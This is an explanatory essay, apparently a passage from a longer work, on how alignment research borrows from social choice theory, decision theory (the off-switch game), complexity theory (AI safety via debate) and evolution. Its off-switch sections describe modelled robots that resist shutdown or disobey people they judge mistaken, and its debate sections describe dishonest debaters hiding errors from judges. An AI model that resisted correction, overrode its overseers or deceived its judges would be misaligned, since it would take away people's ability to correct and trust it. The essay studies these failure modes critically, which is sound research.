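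Nash learning also has a mathematical equivalent in voting theory, a rule called maximal lotteries. In the example with three answers, the rule always picks A, which beats both rivals. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses among them at random.

These results helped voting theorists too. In the classic setting, where voters never make mistakes, the unavoidable distortion grows with the number of candidates. Gölz and colleagues showed that distortion need not grow if voters choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

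Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, soon replied to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores, and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. They focus on the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives before RLHF. That seems more useful to a developer, who can do something about the mismatch, than a worst case over all possible populations, which gives little indication of how much the users of a particular chatbot lose.

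### Where RLHF differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the negative analogy in detail. Its main rows are these:

| | Election (source) | RLHF (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Options | a fixed list of candidates | every possible answer to every prompt |
| Ballots | each voter can rank all candidates | each rater compares a few pairs |
| Voters | a fixed electorate | a sample that may not represent the users |
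| Result | one or more winners | a score for any answer, including unseen ones |

These differences make some theorems much less useful. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out that a limit on distortion that grows with the number of candidates has little value when the candidates are all possible texts. Dai and Fleisig think that lying raters are a less pressing concern when there are so many options. That may be right for individuals acting separately, but an organised group that always marks down one kind of answer wouldn't need to see every option to influence the result.

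The most important difference is in the last row. The Borda theorem assumes that every answer can have any reward at all, independently of the others. A real reward model scores new answers by their features, so its rewards are tied together, and it can then violate even a unanimous preference. Suppose it can use only an answer's length and the number of useful facts in it, with a fixed number of points for each page and each fact. The raters compare three kinds of pair:

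- In 100 comparisons, one answer is a page longer, and 75 raters prefer it.
- In another 100, one answer is ten pages longer and has one more fact. Again 75 prefer it.
- In a single comparison of equally long answers, the rater prefers the one with an extra fact, as everybody would.

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives about +0.6 for each page and −5 for each fact. If one page is worth 0.6, ten should be worth 6, but the second set of votes shows a much smaller advantage. The fit makes up the difference by giving facts a negative score, and one comparison isn't enough to prevent this.

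In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that such failures can happen even when every rater compares every pair. Their result covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Borda never reverses a unanimous preference, so this fault comes from generalisation, not the voting rule. Ge and colleagues also built a rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences under the same restriction. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since found similar violations, and Halpern and colleagues add that these extend to richer kinds of reward model.

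RLHF is exactly a Borda count only in an idealised case with unlimited data and unrestricted rewards. Otherwise, the comparison is an ordinary analogy, and its predictions could be wrong.

### Should voting theory guide alignment?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already face the questions that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, was developed to answer. Developers have to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it. This part of their case is hard to dispute, because developers who don't deliberately choose a rule for these decisions still use one.

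It is less clear how much of the theory's content developers should adopt. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem directly to RLHF. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from such theorems that public input can't work, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. They regard such conditions as one tool among several, including distortion, though they say that redefining distortion for RLHF isn't straightforward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives to standard RLHF that are more explicit about how they combine preferences, but cautions that "some of these connections remain preprint-level rather than settled practice".

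Critics of the Borda rule expect it to reward bland answers because it favours those that nobody dislikes much. Chatbots do often give bland answers, but cautious instructions to raters could produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two reward models on the same votes, one on every vote (Borda) and one on majority labels (Copeland), and use each to train a copy of the same chatbot. The instructions would be identical, so if people found the first chatbot clearly blander, the voting rule would be the likely cause. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the choice of rule would matter much less to developers than they'd expect from the theorems.

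## What happens when a borrowed theorem's assumptions do not hold?

Like the Borda account of reward learning, two alignment proposals depend on borrowed theorems. One uses a result from decision theory to argue that a machine unsure of people's preferences will let them switch it off. The other uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to argue that a person can supervise a far more capable AI by judging a debate. Real people and AI systems violate some of each theorem's assumptions.

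### A machine that gains by asking

The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He proposes building machines without a fixed goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

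Decision theory gives a reason to expect such a machine to accept correction. Free information can't lower the expected payoff of somebody who uses it well, since they could always ignore it. Suppose a company is considering an oil well that is equally likely to earn 3 million or lose 1 million. Drilling without a survey earns 1 million on average. If a free survey reveals the outcome beforehand, the company drills only when the well would be profitable and earns 1.5 million on average, so the information is worth half a million.

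*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the survey with a person. The game has one robot, one person and one decision.

1. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a probability distribution over it.
2. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The better of these is worth max(E[U], 0).
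3. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].
4. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign.

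If U is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can write it as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The person allows the action when z is above −μ/σ. Averaging μ + σz over those cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.84 + 0.24, or about 1.08. Acting at once is worth 1, so the incentive to wait is about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.40.

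The incentive comes entirely from the link between the person's choice and U. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting would never do better than the best of the robot's other two options, acting and switching itself off. A robot that expected lightning would therefore have good reason to protect itself. The theorem gives Hadfield-Menell and colleagues a quantity that grows with the robot's uncertainty and a list of conditions for it to be positive, which is more than the slogan "machines should be humble" provides.

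### When the person makes mistakes

The assumption of rationality is the first to fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's decision to press it would provide almost no information about the driving.

They model a milder kind of error with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the person allows an action worth U with probability

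$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, this person allows an action worth 1 only 73% of the time, but allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. Averaging over the same normal distributions as before, with a mean of 1, gives these incentives to wait:

| Robot's standard deviation | Rational person | Person with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
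| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The less certain robot still asks, but the more certain one goes ahead without asking because it expects the person to block too many good actions. A designer can't fix this just by making every robot very unsure, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more options.

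*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and this formula for mistakes typically unrealistic assumptions. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the game to a series of orders from which the robot gradually learns what the person wants. They proved that an optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If the person sometimes errs, the robot can serve them better by sometimes disobeying, and the more they err, the greater the eventual benefit. The theory that gave the robot a reason to defer therefore also gives it a reason to disobey, at least if it has a correct model of the person.

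Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with incorrect models. Each order was a choice among ten actions, and the person cared about ten features of an action. A robot that left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that just followed orders. For example, if a delivery robot assumes that people care only about speed and cost, an order to take a safer route that is slower and more expensive looks like a mistake. A robot that considered all the relevant features plus some irrelevant ones was more obedient than it needed to be, but still learned to do as well as possible. Designers who aren't sure what matters to people should therefore give the robot too many features rather than too few.

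### When the robot's model is wrong

Simulated robots with missing features at least had the right idea of what counts as good. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a programmer who makes a sign error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal setting for assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it must infer.)

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases the robot has the formula 2 + 52θ instead, so it believes the risky action is worth at least 2 and takes it whatever the person says. Half of those cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the game's average value by 2.5. No action is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average, whatever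 orders they give.

An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is always better than stopping and so treats an order to stop as the person's mistake. If the programmers instead force the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys. This gives 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and work even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

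Milli and colleagues suggested a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model would have led it to follow the person's orders. If not, it keeps obeying. Carey replies that a robot may also misunderstand actions. If it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, then by its own check it will predict the person perfectly while doing the wrong thing every time.

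The value-of-information theorem still holds in all these examples. It guarantees that waiting looks worthwhile according to the robot's own beliefs, which the programmer got wrong. This is a serious limitation because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that, even without a programming error, the machine has less reason to ask as it learns and its uncertainty shrinks. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as the institute's response to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. With a mean of 1, the incentive to ask is about 0.004 at a standard deviation of 0.5 and less than two millionths at 0.25, so even a tiny penalty for asking would outweigh it. A machine that has learned all it can is "fully updated" and has no reason left to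 defer. If it can foresee this, it may prefer to avoid shutdown now, learn people's preferences by watching them, and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem themselves, acknowledging that their result assumes the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information.

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer, since it will already be doing what they want. That's true if the machine's initial range of possibilities included the right answer. If it didn't, more evidence makes the machine confident in the best of the wrong answers, and it stops deferring when people most need it to. Critics and defenders therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether anybody can write down a broad enough range of possible human values.

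Carey doubts it, because exact reasoning over all possible values would take far too much computation. There has been some progress on this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that gave effective help in the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But the designers still chose the list of goals, and Carey's main worry was that such a list would be faulty.

*The Oversight Game* also reports a result by Garber and colleagues that even a machine with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has private information. Suppose a robot can see that a road is clear but its owner can't. The owner would stop it out of caution, so the robot does better by not asking. The robot is right to continue, but the owner can't distinguish it from a robot that is wrong.

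Some researchers have since stopped relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives a machine a small set of separate values, including one for keeping its off switch working, and proves that these values are enough to make it accept correction in a version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* notes that the values have a strict order of priority and that the proof doesn't require the machine to be unsure of people's preferences. This approach avoids the shrinking incentive, but it still requires that the machine really has those values.

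### Why a weak judge could settle hard questions

Even a person who can always stop an AI system needs to know when to do so, which is difficult if the system's work is too complicated to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and training makes both systems better at winning.

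Their case for it starts from a theorem about games. To state it, they replace the human judge with a computer program.

1. The program runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power, such as the cube, of the question's length. The yes-or-no questions it could answer alone make up the class P.
2. If an AI supplies evidence for an answer and the program only checks it, the class grows to NP. A finished sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to find. (Nearly all experts believe that NP is larger than P.)
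3. If a second AI can then object, the first wins only if it has a statement that the judge will accept whatever the objection. This is like asking whether a chess player has a move that wins against every reply.
4. Each further exchange adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply". When the number of exchanges can also grow as a power of the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

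Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. There are 18 below 64. Suppose a debater, Alice, says there are 19. She must then say how many are below 32 and how many are above. The true numbers are 11 and 7, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 11 and 8, her opponent Bob challenges the 8, and she has to split that range too. After six halvings she is left with a claim about a single number, perhaps that 33 is prime, and the judge can see that this is false because 33 is 3 × 11.

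For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes only 100 halvings. A computer that tested every number, at a trillion a second, would need longer than the universe has existed. The judge does some addition and checks whether one number is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob plays perfectly, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

The proof assumes that Bob knows at every stage which half contains the mistake, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues wrote that the complexity arguments were "analogies only", and that debate would work only where "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which experiments would have to establish.

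The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though a win required beating every possible lie about the picture. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

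The honest player did much worse when the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance, winning 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. So part of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit. The game also favored the honest player in a way that a verbal debate doesn't, because neither player could lie about a pixel.

### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they couldn't simply work out the answers.

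Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano found rules to stop most of them. For instance, if a debater used an ambiguous phrase and later changed its meaning, the other side could question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But none of the rules they tried stopped a dishonest debater from supporting a false conclusion with a long argument in which nearly every step was true and neither side knew where the mistake was.

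To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After 20 rounds there are about a million assertions, one of which is false. A judge who checks a thousand at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

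Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that known tests prove isn't prime, but nobody has publicly factored it. A liar who says it is prime can pick a suitable number X and assert that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, but they found no such giveaway in physics debates.

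A judge shouldn't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. If an argument has 100 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, independently, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say that a mistake is very unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere.

In the primes example, Bob could always find the false half because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with limited debaters, we can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions for which somebody could write out the whole argument and a checker could verify it in polynomial time with the help of random choices. They already knew that debaters would be limited, and others, including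 Irving, had raised the general problem some years before. They learned from the experiments how easily an ordinary person could exploit it in plain English.

### Debate with limited debaters

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reworked debate for debaters who have limited time. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. They proved that an honest debater can win with polynomial work even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the work gets longer.

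Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found a difference between human judgement and the computations that interactive proofs usually check. A theorem shows that a weak checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single powerful prover. Its proof turns the steps of the computation into algebra, which requires an exact description of those steps. The proof fails if some steps consist of asking a person, since nobody has a formula for the person's answers. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference, because the source's proof relies on a feature that the target lacks. They showed that competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

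People also disagree, so the protocol has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes a study because the study's method is flawed. The AI must predict what share of human raters would agree that the method is flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the developers ask a sample of raters, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

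This version assumes that small errors in the predictions can't add up to a large error in the final answer. A constant K measures how sensitive the answer is to those errors, and the number of ratings required grows as K². That number can be large even when K is small: with the numbers in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof doesn't show that a few raters would be enough, although proofs often use far larger numbers than practice requires.

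Later papers relax other assumptions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for anything debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about log n pieces of the transcript, where n is the size of the question. Doubling the question's length adds a fixed number of checks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover, because two AI systems may differ in ability and both may be untruthful. One of its methods works if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the final answer.

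The 2023 protocol still requires Alice to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when a person must be able to judge every step. In that case, the debaters have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which again allows arguments with hidden mistakes.

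In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate that she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she has hidden a mistake so well that she can't find it herself, she also can't reliably tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

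This requires a new assumption, *stability*, which means that a small change in the estimates must not reverse the conclusion. A conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence is stable because a few can fail without changing it, while a proof that fails if any one of its thousand steps is wrong is unstable. Without stability, a liar still gains nothing, but Alice may be unable to win even when she is honest. Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments.

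A proof about the best strategy in a debate doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the debate protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, and tested it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still ran into misaligned incentives.

### How well do judges do?

To study debate before AI systems outperform people, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Akbir Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions about short stories. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and the judge could see only the passages of the story that they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures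 were 76% and 48%.

These are large gains, but a verified quotation is like a pixel in the digit game, because the debaters can't fake it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year, including mathematics and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate did better across all the tasks than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the reading tasks, where the judge lacked information, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it.

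Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One pair above that level had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge. Irving and colleagues had predicted something similar in 2018, reasoning from the PSPACE result that there should be a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities would limit debate. Although they made this prediction in advance, it doesn't support the complexity theory much, since anyone would expect a judge who can't follow an argument to get little from it.

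Another problem is that judges may already know the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared what judges believed before each debate with what they decided afterwards.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, on related topics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
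| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The improvement for people is fairly good evidence that debate can change wrong beliefs. A p-value of 1.0 gives no support for the paper's further claim that the benefit carries over to related topics. The results for the two models, each from one of several settings, point in opposite directions and are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they are weak evidence either way.

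Developers mainly want to use debate to provide training rewards, which is a harder test because the debaters learn to exploit the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate makes judges more accurate. An attempt the year before had found no significant gain. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems with known answers and a language model as the judge. When the researchers trained one model directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while accuracy rose briefly and then fell, as in Gao's experiments on overoptimisation. With debate training, both rose.

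That result is the most relevant to alignment so far, though mathematics is a favourable subject because a critic can point to a definite mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a less encouraging 2025 comparison of four games between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but in all four games the overseer's chances fell as the other system became stronger.

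### Does a failed assumption count against the mapping?

A failed assumption weakens the case of anyone who cites the theorem as evidence about a real system. The off-switch theorem does not guarantee that a machine with a faulty model of human values will allow shutdown, and the PSPACE theorem does not guarantee that an honest debater will beat a clever liar. Each proof depends on something that the real system lacks.

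The mappings were still useful because they identified specific assumptions that could fail. Irving and colleagues also compared debate to arguments in court. If that had been their only reason for proposing it, the physics debates would have been hard to learn from, because careless judges, unskilled honest debaters or unfair rules could each have explained the result. But the proof has a specific step at which the honest side picks out the false half, and the debaters couldn't do this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew what to replace. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise named faulty models as a topic for later work, and within a year Milli and Carey had shown what such faults do.

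A failure is more useful when researchers can name the assumption that failed, because they then know what to change or measure. But if they answer every failure by adding an assumption, they can defend the theorem forever without learning anything about AI. Lakatos's demand for novel predictions is a good safeguard against this. A repair should imply something that the old version didn't, and that could turn out to be false.

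Prover–estimator debate passes this test. It implies that honest debaters should do better on questions with many independent pieces of evidence than on equally difficult questions that depend on a long chain of steps. An experimenter could collect questions of both kinds, match them by how often judges answer them correctly without debate, and compare the gains from debate. If the gains were similar, stability would probably not be what matters.

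The theory of the off switch is weaker because a defender can explain any machine that resists shutdown by saying its prior was too narrow, and nobody has said in advance how broad a prior has to be. The theory also assumes that the machine weighs probabilities over human preferences, and it isn't clear that language models do this. They may accept correction simply because they were trained to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference a stable habit.

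Researchers could test whether an AI agent defers because it is uncertain about what the user wants or because deference is a trained habit. They could give copies of the agent a task from a user who has made a few obvious mistakes, tell some copies much more than others about what the user wants, and then have the user order them all to stop. The well-informed copies should disobey more often if uncertainty is the reason for deference, but the extra information should make little difference if deference is a habit.

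## What does the comparison of AI training with evolution support?

The best-known argument that AI systems will acquire goals nobody gave them starts from a historical example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who use contraception. The arguments for debate and for the off switch start from theorems, so a critic can check each of their assumptions.

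Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers.

1. Natural selection keeps the genes that leave more copies, whatever they make an animal want.
2. It gave humans desires for things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food and sex.
3. Once people had the technology, they satisfied those desires in ways that leave fewer descendants.
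4. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, keeps whatever improves a score, whatever that makes the system pursue.
5. So training for a target need not produce a system that wants the target, and the gap may appear only when the system has new options.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains the second step with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts. They didn't need to understand winter, and a brain that could plan for it would have been much harder to evolve. Likewise, genes that linked sugar with pleasure could evolve more easily than genes for a concept of nutrition.

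The modest conclusion in step 5 is sound, because one clear case is enough to refute the claim that selecting for something always produces a creature that wants it. A defender quoted in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says the comparison was originally meant to refute that claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Their book adds premises to reach this conclusion, for instance that some faults in an AI's goals will stay hidden until the AI has reflected on them or built successors. But the history of human desires provides little evidence for these premises about AI.

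The book also cites sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as something people want although nothing in their evolution suggested they would. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that cheap sugar now harms health and fertility, so sucralose brings people closer to what selection favoured. Contraception is a better example because it directly reduces births.

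### Which differences matter?

Hesse's table for the argument looks like this:

| | Human evolution (source) | AI training (target) |
|---|---|---|
| What the process keeps | genes that leave more copies | parameters that score better |
| How it proceeds | many small changes | many small changes |
| What it changes directly | the genome | every parameter in the network |
| Who chooses the conditions | nobody | developers |
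| Is the target a concept the learner has? | no, until recently | often |
| What the result wants | things that once went with fitness | ? |
| What it does with new options | uses contraception | ? |

Bartha's test is to identify which features of the source the explanation relies on. One such feature is that sweet foods tended to be nutritious in the past, and this has a clear counterpart in AI training. People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to approve of helpful ones, so "be helpful" and "win approval" fit the training data about equally well.

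The explanation also relies on our ancestors having no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't desire it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before developers start to shape its behaviour. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, has made this argument since 2023. Defenders of the comparison answer, correctly, that knowing what people want isn't the same as wanting it, as a good con artist shows. Still, part of the reason humans ended up with substitutes for fitness doesn't apply to these models.

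The third row of the table is the most disputed. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome, and gradient descent adjusts all of them.

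Barnett and colleagues think this finer control ties an AI's behaviour much more closely to its training. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They suggest that genes had no room for a full guide to when lying helps, so a simple way to make people seem honest was to make them care somewhat about honesty. A network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound honest without caring about honesty. Pope doubts that evolution favours simple solutions more than gradient descent does.

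So the two sides agree that the genome is small but disagree about what that implies. To settle this, they would need to know whether a network with spare capacity tends to learn the simple motive or the long list of patterns, and they can't determine that from facts about genes.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope's main objection to the comparison is that evolution selects among ways of learning, while gradient descent changes the learned network itself. A genome sets up a brain that learns, much as a developer's code sets up a network that learns. What a person learns is stored in the connections between their brain cells, which their children don't inherit.

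On this view, a hunter-gatherer and a city-dweller are two separate training runs on different data, while the worry about AI concerns how one trained system handles new inputs. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more in behavior than one system does between two situations, so Pope thinks the human case makes AI look less predictable than it is. He explains the taste for ice cream the same way. A person tries it, built-in circuits give a strong reward, and the person learns to seek it out. He advises developers not to reward bad actions, though he admits this is hard when they don't know exactly what a reward model rewards.

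Contraception is harder to explain as two training runs. When the pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, many of its first users were adults who took it because it suited desires they had already formed, so a single system did meet a new option. But their brains had never rewarded them for spreading their genes. The pill therefore shows a gap between people's behaviour and what selection favours, but not between their behaviour and what their own brains had reinforced. It supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if gradient descent corresponds to selection rather than to learning, which is the point in dispute. Which correspondence fits may also vary between systems. The comparison with a genome fits an AI better if it keeps learning after its release, because its developers have then trained a learner.

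Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime. They argue that with people, you do get what you train for, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Human Values Are Contingent* that upbringing works on children because of the brains they start with. For example, people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe, perhaps because our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a template. An AI starts with no such template. This is a fair objection, since an animal with a different brain would not learn the same values from the same upbringing. It leaves open how much of what human brains start with a network can learn from human writing.

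Defenders also point out that technology gave people far more ways to satisfy their desires. They argue that a very capable AI would go through a similar change if it became able to do without people, and that its developers couldn't convincingly test beforehand how it would then behave. That seems right, but the argument is about power and testing, and it doesn't depend on comparing AI training with natural selection.

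### The breeder's view

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of AI safety via debate, considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers shape training on purpose. He suggests animal breeding instead. If careful people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect this breeding to work across the range of present human behaviour, but perhaps to fail at abilities far beyond ours.

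Dogs are the obvious evidence, since breeders wanted animals that get on with people and largely succeeded. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than us.

The pessimist answers with cases where selective breeding went wrong. Experimenters selected insects for small populations and got insects that ate larvae, though they might have hoped for insects that laid fewer eggs. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies, because a hen can also rank first by making her neighbours lay less. Defenders of the book add that selection doesn't correct traits that nobody checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and pugs struggle to breathe because breeders selected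 them for their faces.

The optimist replies that these breeders hadn't thought hard enough about what they were selecting for. The experiment with hens supports this. When the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens for their joint output, the birds became far less violent. But he knew what to correct because the injuries were easy to see.

Breeding also differs from AI training, in ways that support each side of the argument. A breeder has to wait for useful variation, while developers can supply billions of examples of what they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English. But a breeder starts with a sociable animal whose other traits stay much the same, while a network starts with no drives.

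| Feature of AI training | Evolution | Breeding | Learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose what to reward | no | yes | partly |
| It directly changes what produces behaviour | no | no | yes |
| It starts without an animal's drives | yes | no | no |
| What the source suggests about AI | desires for things that went with the target | the chosen trait, with side effects | values close to the upbringing |

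No source matches AI training in every row. Breeding seems the best guide to whether developers can get a trait they select for, because that inference depends on someone choosing the trait and checking the result. The comparison with breeding supports the moderate view that developers will mostly get what they measure and that surprises will come in traits they don't measure. It provides little evidence about systems whose behaviour nobody can check.

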